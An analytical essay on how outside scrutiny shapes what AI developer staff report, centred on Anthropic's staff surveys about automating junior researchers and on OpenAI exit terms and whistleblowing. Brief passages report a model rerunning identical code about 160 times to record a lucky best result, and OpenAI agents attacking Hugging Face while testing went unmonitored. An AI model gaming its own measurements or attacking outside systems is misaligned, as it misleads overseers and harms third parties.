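# How exposing insider judgments to outside scrutiny changes what AI developer staff report

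## What insider judgments are and how outsiders come to see them

An insider judgment is an opinion about an AI model's capabilities or safety that a member of the developer's staff forms by working with the model and cannot fully document. Developers cite these opinions when they argue that a model is safe enough to use, and regulators, courts, investors and journalists can increasingly read them. Exposure is the prospect that people outside the company will see and use a reported judgment. It may change what staff say, write down and leave out.

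Suppose an engineer has used a new model for two weeks when the safety team sends her a form with one main question, whether the model could replace a junior colleague now or within three months. After she begins to answer, she learns that the company may publish the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, reports how 18 staff members answered a very similar question.

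She has no score to support her judgment. She remembers that the model lost track of a long task and that it fixed in minutes a bug she had spent a day on. Anthropic described the same difficulty on a larger scale. Mythos Preview had exceeded the top human thresholds on the company's automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer show that it fell short of a dangerous level. The company concluded mainly from everyday use that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the company's safety policy, made this judgment based on contact with employees and observation of their work. The company considered the judgment informed but found it "inherently difficult" to make its basis clear.

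### Belief, report and record

The engineer's belief is what she would bet on if nobody could ever find out, say a 60 percent chance that the model could do the junior job within three months. Her report is what she enters on the form. The record is whatever is kept afterward, such as the stored form, a chat message in which she explained her answer, or a line in a system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings).

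Candor means reporting what you believe, so an engineer can be candid and still be wrong. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers, who evaluate AI models for a living, doubted that staff can judge well how AI affects their own work. They had run trials on developer productivity and knew how inaccurate such answers can be.

The record can also differ from what staff reported, because other people tally the forms, summarise them and decide which sentence to print. The Responsible Scaling Officer's published conclusion was partly a judgment about other people's judgments. Exposure could have influenced employees who knew that the officer would hear their judgments, an officer who knew that the public would read the conclusion, or both. The record also stays the same if an engineer later changes her mind.

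### The routes outward

Anyone can read a system card, or a risk report, in which a developer assesses the overall dangers of its models. Customers can leave over what they read, journalists can quote it, and researchers can criticize the reasoning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model, which they can do in a system card. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company would pay that penalty, so the engineer who filled in the form has more reason to worry about her employer, who may know which answer was hers.

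Regulators receive documents that the public does not. The California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the state may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor or federal agencies.

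In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before a model goes on the market, according to the law firm BCLP, and report serious incidents on deadlines as short as two days. In return they gain a presumption of conformity, which means regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 and lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. An engineer's opinion that would once have gone no further than their manager could now contribute to a recall.

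Investors see insider judgments through securities disclosure. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus that sets out its risks. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledges concern about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" even "within our organization". The company also presents insider judgment as a business risk. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it admits that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, with no guarantee that it will identify the capabilities it ought to restrict.

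Investors can decline to buy, and they can sue if a prospectus misled them. The State of AI, a little-known commentary site, argues that because of this liability, talk of existential risk that had few consequences for Anthropic as branding becomes a legal representation in a prospectus. Politicians and officials read the prospectus too. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the filing warns of "political backlash" and disproportionate regulatory action over the company's safety stance.

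The company chooses the words in all these documents, but discovery can expose internal messages that nobody edited for outsiders. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, including such messages. Opposing lawyers read them first, and a judge or jury may read them later. According to Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, the lawyers look for evidence that a developer knew of a flaw, especially where it ran a test and cannot show that it acted on the findings. They can also question an engineer under oath about a message she wrote quickly.

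Outsiders also see unedited words through leaks and whistleblowing. A leaker gives material to a reporter or posts it without permission, while a whistleblower takes a concern to someone with the power to act, often under the protection of a statute. A reporter can publish the material and an official can investigate, but the employer may try to fire the source. California's special protection for AI staff covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press. It applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who only answered a survey, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies to her.

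### Rules that can shield a judgment

Privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain communications out of evidence. The kind most relevant to AI developers protects confidential exchanges between lawyer and client made for the purpose of legal advice. Eichen and colleagues considered how far it could cover red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its failures. They wrote while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, and no court had yet ruled on the question. They thought privilege would probably apply if lawyers directed the testing in order to give legal advice. Their example to follow was the retailer Target, which ran two investigations after a data breach, one for business purposes and one under outside counsel, and kept the second privileged.

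The engineer's two weeks of ordinary use would almost certainly fail that test. Most courts look at the primary purpose of a communication, and routine business work does not become privileged because a lawyer joins the conversation. Even when a report is privileged, the privilege covers only the communication, so opposing counsel can still ask employees what the model did. A company that shows part of a privileged report to a regulator may also waive the protection for the rest. Eichen and colleagues therefore judged it safest to disclose nothing from such testing, or as little as possible and at a high level, and a company that follows this advice will tell outsiders only what the law requires.

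A safe harbor is a promise, in law or policy, that nobody will punish a person for a report made under stated conditions or use the report against them. California's statute has something close to this, because its ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption helps a developer whose honest assessment turns out to be wrong. But it does not stop a plaintiff from using that assessment in a suit under another law, and it gives individual engineers no protection.

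In anonymous reporting nobody knows the reporter's name, while in confidential reporting the recipient knows it but must not reveal it, so the protection depends on the recipient's discretion. The California law requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures and give monthly updates to the person who made one, so the channel must let the company reply to someone it cannot identify. Anonymity is weaker when few people could have made the report. If only three people saw a particular failure, describing it would nearly identify the reporter. A staff survey may hide respondents' names from its readers but not from its organisers. METR noted that, on an earlier survey, Anthropic sent direct messages to employees whose answers implied higher risk.

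### Four possible distortions

Exposure could distort the engineer's report in four ways. The examples are hypothetical, and in each she privately holds to her 60 percent.

- Silence means making no report. She leaves the question blank, and the company counts 17 answers where it might have had 18.
- Shading toward the safe answer means moving the report away from the belief, in whichever direction carries less risk for the reporter. She ticks "under 50 percent". The safe answer need not be the one that makes the model look harmless; after an accident, staff may find it safer to sound worried.
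- Strategic hedging means wording a judgment so that nobody can hold it against its author, whatever happens. She writes that replacement "cannot be excluded, given suitable tooling and depending on how one defines the role".
- Channel migration means that frank discussion moves to speech, deleted messages or private groups. She writes "hard to say" on the form and tells her team lead "60 percent" over lunch. Her colleagues still get her candid view, and outsiders lose it.

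These are not equally easy to detect. Missing answers can suggest that staff stayed silent, and a shrinking written record can suggest that they moved their discussions elsewhere, but neither shows what anyone thought. Readers can see hedged wording directly. They can detect shading only if the same person's opinion also appears somewhere else, for instance in a private message.

A chilling effect occurs when fear of the consequences makes people report less candidly. The California statute uses the term, requiring a judge who considers a temporary order to protect one employee to weigh the chilling effect on other employees. Career concerns, meaning the wish to appear able or loyal to the people who decide one's future, can also make reports less candid, even when nobody has made a threat.

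### The case that exposure improves reports

The opposite hypothesis, that scrutiny improves what staff report, deserves equal weight. An engineer who knows that outsiders will read her answer may rerun a few tasks before responding, and may find that the failures she remembered came from an older version of the model. Outside readers also catch careless claims. METR objected to Anthropic's description of its survey respondents as unanimous, because one of them had never directly answered the question, and it expected the company to correct the text. This example concerns the company's summary and does not show that any employee reported more candidly.

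Exposure can also make it risky to stay silent. If the model later causes harm and the logs show that the engineer had seen the warning signs, she will have to explain her blank answer. Companies face a similar risk, since investors can sue if a prospectus omits a known danger. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing concerns risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, as one would expect if liability encourages warning. But Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, so the length alone is weak evidence that liability has this effect.

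The European Code seems to rely on more than outside scrutiny. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include enough independence for staff to assess risks without bias, and internal reporting channels that people use and that get a response.

### Why the effect is hard to observe

A more qualified sentence fits both hypotheses. If a developer replaces "the model is safe" with "the model is probably safe, though we tested it mainly in English", the writer may have checked the evidence or may have wanted protection from blame. A researcher would need to know what the writer believed and what they would have reported if they expected no outside readers, but hardly anyone collects this information. The cleanest test would put the same question to two similar groups of staff and tell only one group that the answers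 might be published.

Even a reviewer with inside access can miss decisive evidence. METR thought Anthropic's follow-up messages could in principle have pressured employees toward low-risk answers. It had no reason to think they had applied strong pressure, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. The final count would have been the same whether the messages cleared up a misunderstanding or quietly nudged employees to change their answers.

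People who read only the published text are less able to judge how candid it is. Nolan called the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus perhaps the wildest ever from a company seeking to go public. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the same document mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Nolan compared the filing with those of other companies, while thezvi compared it with thezvi's own view of the danger. Neither comparison measures candor, which would require knowing the private views of the people behind the text, in a company of about 5,300 employees.

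Scrutiny may also change the belief itself. An engineer who has to defend an answer of "unlikely" for a month may come to believe it, and one who expects hard questions may reconsider and change her mind for good reasons. In a survey taken after either change, her report would match her belief.

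## Staff surveys published as safety evidence

Anthropic published internal staff survey results alongside Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Each time, the company asked a small group of employees whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. The Opus 4.6 survey is the most useful of the three for studying the effects of outside scrutiny, because outsiders can see what staff first answered, which of them the company then contacted, and what it published afterward.

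The question came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The version then in force had a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, a level of model ability at which the policy required stronger safeguards. A model crossed it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company worried that such models might speed up AI development so much that its risk assessment methods would stop working. For a while it could use benchmark tasks to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, since a model that failed them could hardly do the job. Opus 4.5 roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set as the limit for ruling this out easily, and the company began to rely on its staff's judgment.

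### The majority rule for Opus 4.5

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, its coding tool. None believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering role. The company gave similar reasons, saying it expected the model to lose coherence over several weeks of work and to collaborate less well than a junior researcher would.

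Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the rule for interpreting the answers. By his account, Anthropic would treat the threshold as not crossed if a majority of respondents thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and a majority put their productivity gain below threefold. With 18 respondents, eight could have said the model could do the job and the first condition would still have been met. Greenblatt thought that if even a quarter of staff said this, it would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that the model could do the job.

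A rule that tolerates a few yes answers has some merit. In any group a few people will misread a question or answer it carelessly, and a company that treated one yes as decisive would declare the threshold crossed by mistake. But staff at an AI developer do different kinds of work, and the four or five who say yes may be the ones whose work best reveals what the model can do, yet a majority rule would outvote them. Nobody said yes about Opus 4.5, so the company never had to choose between a tolerant rule and a strict one.

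Greenblatt agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.5 was very probably below the threshold. He based this mostly on evidence other than the staff survey, including the assumption that the model was not far more capable than its predecessors. He wanted the company to publish the exact questions and to survey only people who had used the model for more than a week or two.

Anthropic did not expect such surveys to matter much in future. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. These reports assess the danger that a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. Writing one would meet the main requirement attached to the AI R&D-4 threshold, whether or not the model had crossed it. Anthropic already had the security that the other requirement called for. An employee who understood this would have known that a yes was unlikely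 to stop a release, so answering yes ought to have been easier.

### How five of sixteen became none

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead chose 16 technical staff, including people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because the heaviest users may have work that happens to be easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who rarely use a model cannot judge it well. This time it set no pass mark in advance, and wrote only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all of the company's internal domains.

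The company asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling and scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Someone at Anthropic then contacted only the five who had not answered "unlikely". The company's reason was that several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes. Some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, and some reported that it made them only slightly more productive. An employee who thinks that a model can replace a colleague but that it cannot complete a week's work has probably misunderstood one of the questions. According to Anthropic, each of the five had been judging an easier or different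 threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

The written comments make this explanation easier to believe. Several respondents felt that the model had enough "raw power" for the job and sometimes finished a junior researcher's week of work in less than a day, with some hand-holding. They also thought that fixing its poor grasp of context and limited tooling would take significant effort. A person with that view could answer "likely" or "unlikely" in good faith, depending on how much hand-holding they would accept in a replacement.

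Anthropic printed the first answers in the detailed results. Its summary stated that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could be made into a replacement within three months. Its Risk Report from the same month was just as categorical: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

That was not quite accurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question, as METR had objected. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR said a missing response had been miscounted as a negative one. It suggested that Anthropic instead report one participant with no direct answer and fifteen who, after follow-up, put the chance below 50 percent.

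Anthropic inferred one respondent's answer and counted it as though the person had given it. Nobody reading the Risk Report alone could have known this. Anthropic may have been right about what the person meant, and one respondent makes little difference to the level of risk.

The choice of whom to contact matters more, because it could lower the count of yes answers but not raise it, even if every conversation was fair. Suppose two of the eleven who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question and imagined a much stricter test than the one intended. If Anthropic had spoken to all sixteen, it might have ended with two people who believed the model met the threshold. Speaking only to the five could not have added those two to the count.

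METR itself worried that the messages might have pressured employees, but it rated this a minor issue. The respondent who never gave a direct answer is weak evidence in the company's favor, since a company determined to get sixteen noes would presumably have pressed that person for one.

Anthropic also published enough for readers to undo its correction, since they can take the original counts of eleven, three and two and ignore what happened next. The company called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote that the margin was unclear. So exposing this document to outside readers did not lead Anthropic to hide the awkward answers, though the company did put a cleaner number where most people would look.

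### The wording of the questionnaire

METR saw the survey questions, which Anthropic has not published, under an agreement that let the company veto the review. The form was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 was the company's next AI Safety Level, and according to the opening line, respondents' answers would be one of the main inputs in deciding whether to rule it in or out. The key question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

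METR did not think it wrong to tell staff what the survey was for, but found it plausible that the title and opening would make them somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4, since people tend to favor answers they know their audience hopes to hear. The label is harder to defend because respondents could see from it what the company expected before they answered, while the opening line allowed for either result. METR classed both as minor issues and recommended neutral wording.

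METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent had to choose the same option as one who put it at 45 percent. Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, but answers in this format could not show that, even if everyone answered honestly. METR proposed adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting respondents write in any percentage.

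Coarse options also make the effects of exposure harder to see. Suppose an engineer privately estimates 40 percent but would report 10 percent to help the company. If one box covers both numbers, she ticks it either way. If the survey asked for an exact percentage, she would have to write a false number to help the company, and an investigator who later found her private estimate could compare the two.

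METR already doubted that staff can judge how AI affects their own work, and it was especially sceptical of their guesses about how far better tooling could take a model they had barely used. It asked Anthropic to describe what access respondents had to the model and for how long. It also pointed out that full replacement might be the wrong thing to ask about. If AI systems did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the research direction, no researcher would count as replaced under the survey's question, but progress could still accelerate enormously.

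METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. METR had run its own evaluations of the model, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. The reviewers would probably have disagreed if they had had to rely only on the evidence in the original Risk Report. Greenblatt had reached much the same position on Opus 4.5, so two informed outside readers accepted Anthropic's conclusions while giving little weight to its staff surveys.

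### What zero out of sixteen can show

METR listed the small sample as a minor issue. If the sixteen respondents were a random draw from a large pool of similar staff, and a share *p* of that pool would say that the model meets the threshold, the chance that all sixteen say no would be (1 − *p*)^16. If one in ten would say yes, that chance is 0.9^16, or about 19 percent. It falls to 5 percent when *p* reaches about 17 percent, so a count of 0 of 16, taken at face value, is compatible at the usual 95 percent level with up to about a sixth of similar staff disagreeing.

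Leaving out the person who never answered directly makes the count 0 of 15 and raises the bound slightly, to 18 percent. If that person meant yes, the bound is about 26 percent.

The first answers look quite different. Before the follow-ups, five of the 16 respondents (31 percent) answered something other than "unlikely". The exact 95 percent interval runs from roughly 11 to 59 percent, so the survey could not rule out that more than half of similar staff would have done the same. All of these ranges are also too narrow, because Anthropic picked its respondents by hand.

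These figures are shares of staff, not probabilities that the model has crossed the threshold. If all sixteen respondents privately put that probability at 40 percent, they would all tick the lowest box, and the share of yes answers would be zero despite the risk they saw. The share could also be 31 percent when the risk is close to zero, if five people misread the question and answered yes by mistake while the other eleven were nearly certain that the model falls short. The sixteen answers are also not independent, because the respondents work with the same model and read the same internal messages, so they may all be wrong for the same reason.

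### Mythos Preview, without the follow-up

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview and reported that one thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave the model a 50 percent chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying dialogue would lower these numbers, as it had for the previous model, but published them unchanged without holding one.

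| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 16 | 18 |
| Already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Replacement within three months | 3 ("likely") | 4 ("50% chance") |
| Everyone else | 11 | 13 |
| Follow-up | All five in the two middle rows | None |
| Summary count | 0 of 16 | 1 and 4 of 18 |

Nearly all of the difference between the two published results comes from the follow-up conversations. The first answers barely changed, from 31 percent of respondents to 28 percent, although Anthropic considered Mythos Preview far more capable. A reader who compared only the summary counts would wrongly conclude that staff had become much more worried as the models improved.

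Only one of the two surveys had follow-up, but too much else changed between them to isolate the effect of follow-up. The models differed, and presumably so did many of the respondents. Some of the wording changed too, and "likely" is not the same answer as "a 50 percent chance." Anthropic also rewrote its policy between the surveys. The new threshold was the ability to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or to accelerate AI progress dramatically, for instance by doubling its pace. A yes to the old question about one junior researcher no longer meant that a model had crossed the threshold, so staff had less reason to hesitate before answering yes.

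It is also unclear why Anthropic skipped the conversations. METR had sent the company a draft list of its disagreements on 25 March 2026, two weeks before the Mythos Preview card appeared. Anthropic may have avoided another one-sided round of messages because of the criticism, or it may have been short of time.

A proper test of the company's prediction would use one model and one questionnaire. Anthropic could choose half of the respondents at random, speak to all of them whatever they had first answered, and leave the other half alone. If answers in the first half moved toward "unlikely" and almost never away from it, that would support the prediction, but it would not show whether people had understood the question better or had sensed which answer was wanted. Without such a test, the prediction rests on five conversations about another model. By publishing it, Anthropic also told its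 staff that it would regard a yes next time as a probable misunderstanding. Five people had still given that kind of answer after the Opus 4.6 card made the earlier follow-ups public, so the prospect of a message from a colleague had not deterred everyone.

### Other insider judgments in the Mythos Preview card

Anthropic relied less on the survey here than it had for Opus 4.6. It called reports from internal users inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable, and relied mainly on the everyday experience whose basis it found hard to make clear. It illustrated that experience with examples of the model's failures. In one, the model reran identical code in about 160 experiments, trying to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best. In another, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written and found more after asking twice for a fact-check.

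Examples like these give readers specifics they can dispute, which a count of opinions does not. But Anthropic chose them by searching internal complaints for cases that were representative and easy to share, so they are all failures and don't show how often the model succeeds.

Anthropic depended even more heavily on its staff to judge whether AI was speeding up its research. Its measure of progress across many benchmarks rose faster with Mythos Preview, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on where the analysts placed the change in trend. If AI systems had caused the acceleration, that would have been a sign of the feedback loop the policy was meant to catch. Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the main advances, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. The company described these interviews as its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was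 least able to substantiate in public.

The interviewees may well have been right, because the models available to them were weaker. Still, it is flattering for researchers to remember a discovery as their own, and in this case that answer also suited the company.

In the first weeks of internal use, several employees reported that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic checked each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that investigating only positive claims introduced some selection bias. The same objection applies to the Opus 4.6 follow-ups.

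### The fourfold productivity gain

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI help. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. For Opus 4.6, staff had reported gains of 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent and an average of 152 percent, or about 2.5x. A geometric mean cannot exceed the ordinary average, so the comparable figure for Opus 4.6 was at most about 2.5x. Reported productivity therefore rose a good deal between the two surveys, while the share of staff expecting a replacement hardly changed.

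The new figure, a geometric mean of four, might have failed the second half of the rule Greenblatt had described for Opus 4.5, which required most respondents to put the gain below threefold. A mean that high makes it likely, though not certain, that most people answered three or more. Anthropic was no longer using the rule, and argued that individual productivity translates poorly into progress because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that the gains it had observed sped up overall progress less than twofold, and that doubling the pace would take productivity gains roughly ten times as large.

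In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered one possible meaning of "four times", which is that the company would do equally well without AI if all its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. He did not believe AI was helping that much. He guessed, with low confidence, that the figure was about 1.55, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he believed the speed-up was really fourfold, he would cut his median forecast for a fully automated coder from four years away to about 1.3 years.

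But an employee could answer "four" to a different question without exaggerating. Suppose she used AI to finish a dozen small analyses in a week that would have taken her four weeks by hand. Without AI, she would have skipped most of them and done the two that mattered, so the gain to the company is much smaller. Greenblatt also distinguished the effect of making existing staff faster from the effect of hiring more people, which is worth less for the same multiple, and from the share of work that AI systems do. Anthropic had not published the question, so readers could not tell which of these quantities respondents had in mind.

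The two sides also disagree about how much a given speed-up would matter. In Greenblatt's model, if staff work *L* times as fast with *C* times the computing power for experiments, algorithms improve *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45 times as fast. If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect, so the overall pace would be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times the old one. For the overall pace to double, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

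Anthropic's estimate implies a speed-up of about 40 times. For that to produce only a doubling, the exponent on labour in Greenblatt's formula would have to drop from 0.55 to about 0.25, a little below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that he considers even somewhat plausible. He allowed for a more innocent explanation, that staff may have been reporting a general impression of helpfulness. In that case, "forty times" would refer to future survey answers rather than anyone's actual speed. He asked Anthropic to say so if it thought the survey meant little.

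Redwood Research recommended that a third party interview employees, managers and leaders in a standard way across companies. Greenblatt cared less about a representative sample than about finding people who understood the different meanings of productivity and had thought about forecasting. He also wanted precise estimates from particular individuals, such as Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Such estimates would clear up much of the ambiguity, but one attributed to a named executive will attract far more attention from journalists and investors than an anonymous survey answer.

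Exposure could plausibly have pushed the two sets of answers in opposite directions, since a large productivity gain makes a product look good and a low chance of replacing researchers makes it look safe. Staff reported both, which would be expected if they shaded their answers to suit the company, but also if the model was extremely helpful and still could not be left alone for a week, and the surveys alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

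### Later cards and workplace surveys

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, seven weeks after the one for Mythos Preview. Its table of contents lists five examples of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers but, unlike the earlier card's, has no heading for survey results. Anthropic may still have surveyed its staff, but it had less need of their answers because it judged the new model less capable than Mythos Preview and could rely on its conclusion about the stronger model.

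Some answers sound less guarded in a staff survey that Anthropic ran for purposes other than safety. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and held 53 interviews about how AI was changing their work, as Shibu reported in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (2025). One employee said that coming to work felt like putting oneself out of a job, and the company published the remark. Others worried about losing their coding skills, or expected AI to end up "doing everything" in the long run. The difference in purpose may not explain the difference in tone. These engineers weren't being asked to help rule a dangerous capability in or out, but they were also answering open questions about their own futures, which invite franker replies than a box marked "unlikely".

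Anthropic managers answered a more concrete question in April 2026, the month of the Mythos Preview card. About a third of those running machine-learning teams and a fifth of those running software teams said they were hiring less because of AI, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* traces the figures to the company's report on its own employment, which also found that junior staff had fallen from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires.

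Hiring decisions are a useful check on opinion, because a manager who overestimates the model ends up short-staffed. But these figures do not contradict the 13 of 18 colleagues who expected no replacement within three months. Anthropic tripled in size in a year and hired more technical staff overall, so juniors became a smaller share of a growing number of hires. A team can also manage with fewer juniors when its senior engineers give routine work to AI agents, even if no agent could do a junior researcher's whole job.

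## What AI staff say in public, to reporters and in private chats

In a staff survey, the employer writes the questions and usually knows who answered. AI staff also talk about their work to colleagues, reporters and strangers online, so an outsider can compare what they tell audiences they trust with what they tell audiences they have reason to fear. The comparison is rough because the speakers and the subject usually change with the audience.

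### OpenAI's exit terms and the 2024 letter

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI who refused to sign its exit agreement could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper of Vox, who had seen the agreement, wrote that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life, and even from admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

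Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the reply of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. On 23 May the company promised never to cancel vested shares and released most former staff from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

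Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell what a former employee's silence meant. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the days that followed, estimated that over 500 people may have signed. Only five had publicly reported their release. In a comment offering a possible reason for the low number, one former employee said OpenAI had lifted their ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning that ban, so they said nothing until the company gave permission.

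Another commenter, who had left OpenAI and worked with METR, could not recall ever weighing the financial penalties and found that other pressures did more to discourage criticism. Ordinary confidentiality agreements cover anything an employee observed internally. Companies can also become less willing to collaborate, or make life harder for a critic's colleagues. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than advocates. If this was typical, removing the threat to people's shares left most of the pressure in place.

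On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked the companies not to punish risk-related criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who then worked at OpenAI but only two of the seven who had left it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name.

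Those four probably would not have taken part without anonymity, but it kept readers from knowing how senior they were. Readers also could not know how many colleagues had declined to sign. According to The Decoder, OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a safety committee that included Altman. The signatories wanted a way to reach people the company did not employ.

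### Group chats and private dinners

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on the early training of models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts seen by 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In a statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he claimed that many executives and researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He didn't name them, so nobody can check his claim against what they said.

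His colleagues' messages support part of it. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, adding that it was now public-facing. Another wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken the group chat public. The New York Times obtained these messages for an article that The Irish Times republished. They suggest that at least some staff had voiced similar fears privately before Coxon went public. But whoever shared the messages chose which ones to share, and the reporters chose which of those to quote. An employee who thought Coxon was exaggerating may have said so in the same chat without being quoted, or may have kept quiet while others congratulated him.

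The same article, citing a dozen employees, describes staff of several companies meeting in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to organise efforts to raise awareness of AI risk. Six of the sources said that some staff were urging executives to pause development. These meetings are not clear evidence of channel migration, because people who organise against their employer's plans have always had reason to meet where the employer cannot listen. An engineer could plan an open letter over dinner and still write a frank assessment of a model in the company's files.

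The article shows that the private channels exist, but not that staff used to assess models in writing at work and have since moved those assessments elsewhere. Some of the conversations took place on office systems, so not everyone was hiding what they said.

Staff have other reasons to distrust those systems. In July 2026 researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. One said he could have used it to read employees' messages on Slack, OpenAI's chat platform. OpenAI's head of information security wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, and later apologised. The New York Times obtained that message too, according to its report, which DT Next, an Indian newspaper, republished. Staff who followed the episode learned that hackers and newspapers could get hold of their Slack messages.

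### Emails, unnamed sources and official replies

The same report, from 29 September 2026, was mainly about more serious messages. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, two employees had emailed executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures.

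These employees sent a specific written judgment to people with power over their careers before events proved them right, though they would not let the newspaper print their names. Their written warning counts against the idea that staff no longer put frank assessments in company records. It may even have been prudent, because an employee who has warned in writing is hard to blame afterward.

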